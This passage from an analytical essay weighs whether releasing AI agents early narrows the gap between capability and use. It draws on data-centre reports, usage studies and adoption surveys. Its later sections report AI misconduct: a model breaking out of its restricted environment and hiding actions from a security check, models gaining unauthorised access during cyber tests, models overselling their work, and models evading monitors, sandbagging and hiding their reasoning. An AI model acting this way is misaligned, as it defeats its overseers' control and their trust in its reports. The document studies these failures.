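If early spending uses up later growth, the effects should appear first in data centres, where companies have spent most. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that at least 47 large American projects had been delayed, withdrawn or officially refused in 2026 by October. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein considered only about 35% of planned American projects credible. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, counts 16 projects halted in the third quarter, and McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, puts that quarter's halted investment at an estimated $64 billion. Counts vary with the method, however, and The Economist had already found at least 20 cancellations in the first quarter.

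In *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*, Industrial Info Resources accepts that the cancellations and local bans are real but reports that companies are still starting more projects. Bousquin (2026), in *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums*, likewise finds the largest technology companies still pursuing data centres worth billions of dollars. These findings are compatible with the reports of cancellations, because one developer can cancel a plan for 2029 in the same month that another starts work on a site it bought two years ago. If the cancellations continue, construction should slow later.

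Christiano's reasoning best fits the physical shortages. The Week's *Data centers* lists shortages of workers, gas turbines and room on the electricity grid, and cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may come into use in the near term. Companies that built early presumably took many of the available turbines and grid connections, so later ones must wait for more.

Money may also be running short. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, expects the United States to spend more than $10 trillion on AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032, or about 3.6% of its national output each year. Gerke notes in *Amerikas KI-Goldrausch verliert an Schwung* that this is a larger share than the country spent on railways in the 19th century. He also cites the research firm Gartner, which calculates that companies renting out specialised AI data centres need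 $8.5 trillion in revenue by 2030 to justify their plans, but expects the AI companies that rent from them to earn at most $3.6 trillion. Spending cannot keep multiplying for long. If the four largest companies doubled their combined 2026 budget three more times, they would spend about $6 trillion a year, nearly five times what Van Nieuwerburgh expects the whole country to spend in an average year.

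Voters have slowed construction for other reasons. On 3 November, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local ballot measures on whether they wanted data centres in their communities, and rejected all but one, according to The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun*. People complained of higher electricity bills, strained water supplies, pollution and deals that officials had made without consulting them. A slower boom might have provoked less anger, so this is another way that fast progress now can slow progress later. But this opposition doesn't use up the potential for later growth. A new governor or a cheaper source of electricity could revive construction, whereas changing the law can't make a factory produce turbines faster.

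So the slowdown gives some support to a positive r for spending on computing power, but it supports early release of agents only if releases helped cause the spending. An advocate who credits release with using up turbines and investors' patience must also accept that it helped get the data centres built. The later delay is useful only if dangerous systems need more computing power than companies will have by then. If the data centres now under construction are enough, the boom has shortened the time before dangerous systems arrive, and the slowdown will come too late to make up for it.

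Slower building may not slow AI itself by the same amount, either. The column in Mint argues that scarce computing power would force investors to limit what laboratories spend on new models, because investors would want the chips used for paying customers. The scarcity might also give regulation time to catch up. But a laboratory that expects to win a race could turn customers away and keep training. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the chips they have. And The Week quotes a Bloomberg columnist's warning that companies may end up with more chips than their working data centres can hold. The surplus chips would be a hardware overhang, ready for use as soon as the buildings and power lines were finished.

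### If agents need practice in the real world

So far deployment has mattered mainly for the money it brings in. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that it also contributes to progress more directly, because AI systems become good at whatever they get to practise, and they can practise most work only by doing it in the real world. If so, developers will get strong agents by releasing weak ones, and laboratory research cannot replace those releases.

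Reed starts by observing that AI's abilities are uneven. A model can beat law graduates in a bar exam without being able to practise law. He thinks this is because the internet contains plenty of writing about most jobs but few step-by-step records of anyone doing them. Programming is the main exception, since the text of a program is the work. He compares training on writing about other jobs to teaching a computer chess from commentary instead of games. Developers fill these gaps in the training data by hand. Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises for AI, describes one engineer spending a week on each failure noticed in a leading model.

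Reed argues that better algorithms, even if they need fewer examples, won't help where there are none. He doesn't expect simulations to provide the examples either, because a system that practises on tests its developers have written learns to pass those tests, which may be a different skill from doing the real work. The "Goodhart" in his title refers to this problem, after the rule that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. He mentions that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. Simulations also can't supply information that doesn't exist until people act, such as which of two new products customers will prefer when they haven't yet seen either.

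A more serious difficulty for Reed is that an agent might learn on the job. People do well in unfamiliar places because they learn as they go, and a laboratory might find an algorithm that lets AI do the same, but faster. Reed doubts that researchers could recognise such an algorithm without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But they might not need the whole economy for that, since a few dozen cooperative firms could supply a good deal of variety.

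Reed calls some of his claims bombastic and one of the main ones partly a guess. If he is broadly right, r for deployment is low and perhaps negative, because each release produces the experience that the next agent needs. Early release would then speed up progress more than its revenue alone would. But his argument weakens the main reason for releasing agents early. Agents kept in the laboratory could not build up a large stock of unused skill at running companies or hospitals, because they would never have practised, so a later release would bring much less skill into use all at once.

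Restrictions on sales might not limit AI agents' practice for long. Reed expects that AI companies could go into business themselves, taking over one industry after another and learning from their own customers. An assistant never sold to an accountancy firm could still learn accounting at a firm its developer owned.

Dangerous skills may also be among the exceptions. Developers can check mathematical proofs and test programs inside the data centre, and in October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that claimed to answer 377 open questions in mathematics. Computer hacking is similar, because an attack on a test system either works or fails, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Cunningham and colleagues allow for the same split in their model, where AI might quickly get better at improving algorithms while its usefulness in the wider economy lags. In that case, a developer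 that withheld its office assistant could delay a competent AI accountant by years without delaying the point at which its in-house agents became expert hackers.

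## Whether use catches up with capability

An AI developer's own agents may become expert at some jobs long before most firms let an AI assistant send an email unchecked. Early release can keep the gap between capability and use small only if people give agents more permissions at least as fast as developers improve the models. The most detailed public evidence on how people extend these permissions comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of its customers.

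### How long people let an agent work

Anthropic used two sets of data. One was complete sessions from Claude Code, its coding agent, in which researchers could see when the agent worked, when it stopped and who stopped it. The other was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. This sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not examine the steps before and after each call.

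Anthropic measured the length of turns in the Claude Code data. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds during the study, but the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

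Anthropic sees a use gap here because the longest turns lengthened steadily, as though people were gradually finding out what their existing models could do. If users had only been waiting for better models, those turns should have lengthened abruptly with each new release. Anthropic suggests that heavy users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious work, and that the product improved. Trust and more ambitious work would narrow the use gap, but product improvements narrow the engineering gap instead.

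After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic guesses that this was because users and their projects changed, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more limited tasks at work. If so, changes in users and projects could also have made turns longer, and part of the earlier rise may have had little to do with trust.

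### Approvals and interruptions

Claude Code originally required users to approve every action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, on about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

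These two findings are consistent. A clerk who approves each of an AI assistant's emails has little reason to interrupt it, because she can refuse a bad draft. Once she lets it send mail by itself, she has to watch it and step in if it starts writing to the wrong customer. Anthropic concludes that experienced users change how they supervise an agent rather than stop supervising it.

This is the study's best evidence for early release. If people extend an agent's permissions as they gain experience, those who start sooner will have extended more of them by the time stronger models arrive. But the experienced users were unusual. Anthropic counted only those who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Users that keen may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

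The agent also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic trains its models to ask such questions, so a developer can widen or narrow the gap between capability and use through training, even if users don't change any settings.

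Some of the autonomy that people withhold is more than the agent could have handled. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply technical context the agent lacked or to correct a mistake it had made.

### Turn length and time horizon

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at nearly five hours, while the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. The first figure measures how long tasks take human experts and the second how long Claude runs, so their ratio doesn't show that people use a seventh of what the model can do.

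Anthropic itself warns against this comparison, because a time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, while the 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. If an agent works seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn covers about five hours of human work, and the apparent gap disappears. METR's agents also have nobody to consult and can do no real damage, whereas an agent in real use pauses to ask questions and its user may stop it.

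A 50% horizon also overstates what a firm could safely start using now, since no firm can let an assistant handle invoices that it gets right only half the time.

Anthropic's data on its own employees does not depend on the comparison with METR. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These changes could reflect a closing gap between capability and use, but they could also reflect better models, some of which Anthropic released during those months.

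### Where agents work

Nearly half of the tool calls in the wider sample were for software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and online retail each accounted for a few percent at most. Programmers can test an agent's work by running it, but checking a legal argument or a diagnosis may take almost as much expertise as producing one. Trust may therefore grow more slowly in law and medicine than it has in software.

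About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. People had some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, partly because approving hundreds of steps one at a time is impractical. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, though that is still roughly 8,000 in the sample.

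These percentages come from Claude's classifications of the calls, and for privacy reasons Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand. When its researchers checked the method, they found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. Claude also could not reliably distinguish real work from tests, or detect whether a customer's staff reviewed the result afterwards. Long jobs count for more than short ones because they involve more calls.

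The study also covers only one company's customers, and outsiders can't easily repeat it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a few laboratories hold most of the data on real use, and that the analyses they publish often answer their own questions. In a pilot that year, three outside research groups designed studies of Claude's users, although Anthropic still collected the data.

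### What changed during 2026

Anthropic studied Claude Code again in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction set off around ten actions, and sometimes more than a hundred. The paper doesn't update the earlier figures on turn length or approvals.

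People who knew their subject got more out of the agent. It took an average of 12 actions per instruction from experts and five per instruction from novices. By Anthropic's strictest measure, which requires evidence such as passing tests, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, while users at intermediate level or above succeeded in 28% to 33%. Training as a programmer made much less difference. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert here even if she has never written a script. Releasing agents to more professions could therefore narrow the gap between capability and use, but mainly among people who already know the work well enough to direct the agents.

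The work also changed over those seven months. Repairs to broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to 20%. Anthropic estimated from freelance job postings that the average task became 27% more valuable. The analysis leaves out sessions with no human participant, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. Agents have the most autonomy in these sessions, so it remains unclear how much control people have over agents in general.

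Even when people make the decisions, they may be following the agent. In the randomised trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. At points where more than one answer was reasonable, the researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour. The analysts went with that option 86% of the time. A count of decisions would credit those choices to the analysts, but measured by influence, the agents had more autonomy than their permissions suggested, and the use gap was smaller than it looked.

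According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, since August new sessions on its individual and team plans have started in a mode where a second AI system checks the agent's actions, so the user no longer has to approve each one. Users who had set a different default kept it, and large corporate customers still have to opt in, which gives their administrators time to review the change. It had taken months of practice for the share of sessions without manual approval to double, but a new default can raise it within days, even if users have gained no experience. The old approval figures are therefore a poor guide to how fast a use gap can close.

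### How many firms use AI

Surveys of businesses show slower growth. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the results, shows the share answering yes rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. At that rate, the share would double in about 21 months.

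The bureau has reworded the question twice, which makes it harder to compare results over longer periods. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI "in producing goods or services". Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated that employment-weighted use had slipped to 11% on that wording. The bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and the share has climbed fairly steadily since. In October 2026 it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) calls this change absurd. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new wording doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

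Firms have adopted AI a little faster than they planned to. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using it within six months. Large firms are well ahead, with an average of 40.7% of those with at least 250 employees using AI by October. That is why the bureau's working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts AI use last winter at 18% of firms, but at 32% when it weights firms by number of employees.

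But a firm counts as a user if one employee asked a chatbot one question in two weeks. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves averaged only an hour and a half of use a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

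The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June and asked about agents specifically (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. The share of all respondents who credited AI with any contribution to operating profit was also unchanged, at 37%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and respondents interpreted "scaling" for themselves, but neither problem obviously explains why the figure rose only at the larger organisations.

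Firms also hold back for reasons other than caution. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that running costs had limited their use of AI. Kiplinger also lists old computer systems that scatter a company's data, difficulty verifying agents' identities, and resistance from employees. A small shop that can't connect an assistant to its accounts would gain nothing from switching off an approval step. Early release mostly gives such firms more time to replace their systems.

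How fast use is catching up depends on whose use is counted. Among Claude Code's most ambitious users, the longest turns nearly doubled in length in about three months, which is faster than most estimates of how quickly time horizons grow. Even occasional use is growing far more slowly among American businesses.

### OpenAI's capability overhang

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) defines a capability overhang as the difference between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. OpenAI estimated this gap by counting the text its models generate while reasoning, on the theory that harder questions need more of it. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, users at the 95th percentile used seven times as much reasoning as the median user. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much.

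The sevenfold figure measures how much users differ from one another, and OpenAI concedes that it is an imperfect proxy for the gap between use and capability. If every subscriber doubled their use, the ratio would still be seven. If the heaviest users lost interest, the ratio would fall, indicating a smaller overhang even though nobody had learned to use the models better. The figure also measures how much reasoning people use, not how much autonomy they give the model. A student who asks a hard mathematics question can use a lot of reasoning without letting the model act on her behalf.

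OpenAI also reports that 19% of active users at its corporate customers had never tried its data analysis tool. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* says that some of them may have no data to analyse. It adds that OpenAI can't see what people do with other companies' models, and that OpenAI's figures don't show that heavier use makes anyone more productive.

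OpenAI stands to profit from the remedy it proposes. Its report recommends deeper use of AI and advertises a programme that brings its products into schools, health systems and governments. Its finance chief made the same argument to business readers, as Fortune (2026) reported, and heise online points out that customers who depend on OpenAI would find it costly to leave. Surveys of firms also find shallow use, which supports OpenAI's claim that there is an overhang. But OpenAI treats unused ability mainly as lost output, so by its measure almost any increase in use is good. The measure leaves out whether the people who extend an agent's permissions have learned to supervise it, which matters to someone worried about a jump in autonomy.

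### A race between two growth rates

A hypothetical example shows why a head start may not be enough. Suppose the office assistant can reliably handle four-hour jobs, but firms let it do only one-hour jobs by itself, so its ability is four times its permission. Ability then doubles every four months and permission every eight. These rates are invented for the example. After t months, the gap has grown by a factor of

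2^(t/4) ÷ 2^(t/8) = 2^(t/8)

After a year, the assistant can do 32-hour jobs, but firms allow it jobs of only about 2.8 hours. The longest job it can do is more than 11 times as long as the longest one firms allow.

Now suppose an earlier release gave firms a head start, so they begin by allowing two-hour jobs. The gap starts at two instead of four, but it still doubles every eight months. After eight months it is back at four, because the assistant can do 16-hour jobs and firms allow only four-hour ones. A head start that doubles use therefore makes the gap reach any given size eight months later, but never closes it.

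The eight months could be very useful to a bank that needs half a year to redesign its payment checks. But release would keep the gap from growing only if it also made permission double every four months, for example because firms copy one another's successes. Slower progress in the models would also keep the gap from growing.

If early release speeds up model development, the head start eventually runs out. Suppose revenue from the release shortens the doubling time of ability from four months to three and a half. The gap then starts at two but doubles about every 6.2 months. Firms would have a smaller gap for the first 28 months than they would with no early release, but a larger one after that, when the models are strongest.

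Real permissions won't grow at a constant rate. The share of firms using assistants must grow more slowly as it nears 100%, while a changed default can raise permissions overnight. The example also treats all permissions as equally wise, so its gap would narrow even if firms let their assistants pay invoices before anyone at the firm had read the logs.

### Agents the public can't see

Staff at AI laboratories have gone furthest in using what their models can do. Mediafax's *Claude, asistentul AI creat de Anthropic, își va dezvolta următorul model*, based on an Associated Press report, gives Anthropic's figures for August 2026. Claude led 26% of the company's research and development, meaning it could do most of a task from start to finish from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with Claude, and around 30,000 agents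 were doing research and engineering.

An accountancy firm that uses the office assistant learns something about invoices, fraud and clerk fatigue, but nothing about supervising thousands of agents that are building the next model. The public can't learn about that from a wider release of weak agents, because no customer has similar work to give them. Outsiders learn about such work from the developers' own reports, occasional inspections like METR's, and accidents that become public.

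When Anthropic released the figures, it said the gap between what leading laboratories know and what the public knows should be as small as possible. Publishing the figures helps narrow that gap, and a company can do it without selling any agents. In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June, OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki (2026) promised everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" and said that a good future can't be one where a few institutions control most of the capability. They also plan for AI systems to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If both plans succeed, people will have much better assistants, but the gap between those assistants and the agents inside OpenAI may still be wider than it is today.

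### Slow diffusion as a safeguard

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, however, think that slow adoption, which keeps use behind capability, is one of the main reasons to expect AI to remain manageable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. Adoption can't go faster than people and organisations change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm, since managers, insurers and regulators in those fields want evidence before they let AI make decisions.

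If they are right, much of what looks like an autonomy overhang is slow adoption. People would take up the unused ability over decades, giving institutions time to adjust. Early release would then do little to prevent a jump, because no jump would be coming. The survey results partly support this view. Small firms hardly changed their use of agents in a year, and even Anthropic gave its corporate customers time to review auto mode before it applied to them.

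Their argument is about averages, but a few users can have a large effect before most others adopt agents. Anthropic put 30,000 agents to work on research without waiting for hospitals to adopt them. If agents speed up AI research, stronger models will arrive even if the rest of the economy is slow to use them. Criminals can also use agents without having to convince an insurer or retrain a workforce. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when three-quarters of American firms were not using AI.

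Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences against misuse outside the model. Email filters, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. They also expect defenders to benefit from AI. But a bank that wants to use an agent to look for fraud has to go through the budget rounds, security reviews and staff training that slow adoption elsewhere, and a fraudster doesn't. Slow diffusion therefore protects a bank from its own mistakes with agents better than from other people's agents. This is a reason to give agents to banks and security teams before criminals have them, during what Toner calls the adaptation buffer. That policy is much narrower than releasing agents to everyone.

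## Whether lessons from weak agents hold for stronger ones

A bank that adopts an agent early learns where that agent fails, but the developer will probably replace the agent within months. Only some of what the bank learned will apply to the replacement, depending on the kind of failure.

Suppose the office assistant misreads a smudged total on an invoice. A better model will probably read it correctly. Firms can learn a lot from the many mistakes of this sort that weak agents make, but such mistakes should become rarer as models improve, which makes the lessons less valuable. Now suppose the bank refuses a payment, and the assistant spends the night trying other ways to send the money. Last year's assistant would have reported the problem and stopped, because it couldn't work on one task for that long, so experience with it gives little warning of failures that come from persistence. Finally,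 an assistant might follow the rules when it sees signs of a test and cut corners otherwise. Weak agents may do this clumsily enough for researchers to catch and study it, but a clean record becomes less reassuring as agents get better at hiding what they do.

### Mistakes that should fade

Even ordinary mistakes don't all become less common at the same rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. One set has 165 general tasks, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. The other has 26 simulated airline customer service tasks, such as handling refunds and changing bookings. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, introduced technical faults and asked the agents how confident they were.

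Accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their overall success rate better. But they were still poor at getting the same result twice, and on the general tasks they were no better at identifying their wrong answers.

The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two assistants each handle 90% of invoices correctly. The first always fails on invoices in foreign currencies and gets everything else right, so it scores 1 on every invoice. The second has a 10% chance of failing on any invoice, so it scores 0.64 on each. A clerk working with the first assistant can learn to handle the foreign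 invoices herself, but with the second she would have to check every invoice.

Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model, so a firm that learned from a weak assistant to check amounts should keep checking them. The study covered only two sets of tasks, with one scaffold for each, which is a narrow basis for general conclusions. Still, its results give firms little reason to drop old precautions just because a new model scores higher.

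When failures do become less common, the cause may be safety training more than greater ability. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models continued from a point where an agent had already begun to misbehave. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct about 94% of the time, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. A model's release date predicted its result better than its size did. But most models mentioned the earlier misconduct less than 10% of the time, even though they usually didn't continue it.

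A newer model can also be worse than its predecessor on a fault that people already knew how to measure. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares successive models from four families and reports that attempts to elicit harmful answers succeeded 8% more often with the newer GPT models and 10% more often with the newer Claude models. The success rate fell by 7% and 5% in the other two families. These were chat models rather than agents.

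### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the clearest case of a failure that weaker models had not shown. OpenAI had built a model to work on its own for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company then let a limited number of staff use it under monitoring.

Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a technical restriction, but the new one often kept trying. In one test, it was told to post its results only on an internal messaging system, but the benchmark's public rules asked for submissions to a public website. The model followed the public rules, and after about an hour it found a weakness in its restricted environment and published the results. In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and hid part of what it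 was doing from an automated security check. It was open about this in its written reasoning and comments to the user.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour, so the company paused access. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, since forgetting them had caused some of the problems. OpenAI had relied heavily on checking individual actions, which can miss a series of steps that each look acceptable but together produce an outcome the user would never have approved. It added a monitor that follows the whole series of actions, known as a trajectory, and can pause a session and alert the user. It also gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done, then restored limited access.

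OpenAI concludes that the experience supports iterative deployment. The experience does support giving a new model to a few people before many, because OpenAI found the problem while it could still withdraw access and learned things it had missed in testing. But it couldn't undo everything. Although it quickly closed the public submission, other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

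The same case weakens the argument that weak agents prepare people for strong ones. Earlier agents had stayed inside their restricted environments partly because they gave up, so even many months of trouble-free use would not have proved that the barriers worked. OpenAI learned about persistence only from a persistent model, and it did so without selling that model to anyone. Its experience with weaker models may have taught it to limit access and keep monitoring, which is valuable for releasing an agent but doesn't show what the agent will do.

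It is also hard to tell how well the repairs work. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misconduct. It gives no rates, so the share caught could have risen from 20% to 50% or from 60% to 99%. OpenAI itself rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity, including a command that timed out but would otherwise have shut down every process the model had permission to stop. A replay is an imperfect test even of known failures, because the model may not misbehave in the same way twice, and it provides little evidence about new ones. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention since access was restored, but that was only several weeks earlier.

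### A known fault in a worse form

Anthropic was similarly surprised, although it had seen milder versions of the problem before. In September 2026, it published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work.

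Anthropic attributes the incidents to two faults. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, for example by treating real websites as part of a simulation, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier models, so it doesn't regard the incidents as a new kind of misalignment. But its audits before release had not shown that the faults could be this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

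Anthropic compared its models in a simulation of the worst incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and four earlier models did so in 21% to 39%. Someone who had run the same test on those four would have expected trouble from Mythos 5, but probably not that much. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions in 31% and 33% of runs. Anthropic advises caution about the exact figures because another AI system was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and because the models that took these actions correctly claimed that the situation wasn't real.

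Greater ability doesn't explain this pattern, since the rate fell again in later models. Anthropic suspects that its training choices contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and one without. Early evidence suggested that the exercises might make the model lazy, and employees found the version trained without them much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the exercises a mistake. A lesson from one model can therefore fail to hold for the next because the developer changes the training, even if the two models have similar abilities.

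Less dramatic faults also occur mostly on larger and harder tasks, according to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026. It describes AI systems overselling their work, playing down problems and claiming to have finished when they haven't. A firm that gives its assistant only short emails to write would therefore see few of these faults.

### Failures an agent may hide

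Anyone who follows an agent's work on a long task can at least see its persistence. If an agent can tell when people are testing it, good test results may not show how it behaves elsewhere. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. They often look for it with a linear probe, a simple program that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is reading a test question or an ordinary request.

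*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the internal signal of evaluation awareness grew with model size in four families of models, following a regular curve called a power law. If that were generally true, researchers could measure the signal in small models and forecast it in large ones. But Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, studied 11 models from three families and found no simple curve that fitted them all. Within a family, the signal sometimes weakened as models grew. In two of the families, the network layer where the signal was easiest to read also moved from late in the smaller models to early in the larger ones, so the best place for a probe in a small model may be the wrong place in a large one.

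A model that internally distinguishes tests from real use doesn't necessarily act on the difference. Manek found that the internal signal was consistently stronger than anything visible in the models' behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the internal distinction in all six models it covers, but likewise treats what a model represents and what it does as separate questions. But the same paper cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

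One of the better reasons for deploying agents is that a developer can watch real use and discover whether an agent behaves well only in tests. But the people watching must be able to recognise misconduct, and recent models have made that harder.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol. But it is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning and has more control over what it writes there. Forkast reports that this control rose from 16.1% in Sol to 60.9% in Astra. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

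OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide, so they show what Astra can do but not that it hides anything in normal use. But they make good monitoring results harder to interpret. Suppose Sol misbehaves seriously in 100 tasks and a monitor catches 80 of them. If Astra also misbehaves in 100 but reveals less in its reasoning, the monitor might catch only 40. The number of flags would halve without any improvement in behaviour. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra respects limits better, so weaker monitoring probably wouldn't fully explain a drop in flags. But a developer can't use flag counts to compare two models' behaviour unless the monitor works equally well on both.

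A model's written reasoning can unintentionally mislead a monitor. When Anthropic showed the Mythos 5 incident to one of its monitors, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had asserted in its reasoning that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Developers had learned from earlier models that reading the reasoning helps to catch misconduct, but here it made misconduct harder to catch. Other, newer Anthropic monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

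The design of the model may change too. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which means some of its reasoning steps are not in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that the first press report of this had caused undue alarm and left out how far the company had limited the technique. Even limited use would leave less to read for people who learned to supervise agents by reading their reasoning.

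### Fixes that carried over

The most encouraging evidence is about correcting faults in models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery, leaking private information and obeying instructions hidden in a document, the last of which the invoice fraudster would exploit in the office assistant. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single chip, and received scores on three to five tests. The researchers kept a further test hidden from the agents.

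For all ten faults, the best method improved the result on the hidden test. The researchers then applied the methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, and the gains held. The methods usually also reduced the fault in longer conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke it. For deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while ideas from human researchers closed 20%. The comparison is unfair to the human researchers, who couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, but this doesn't affect the finding that the gains held in larger models.

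In a second experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, designed training data for an early version of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Opus 4.8 scores 158. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the 72% scored by the model Anthropic released after full alignment training. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples.

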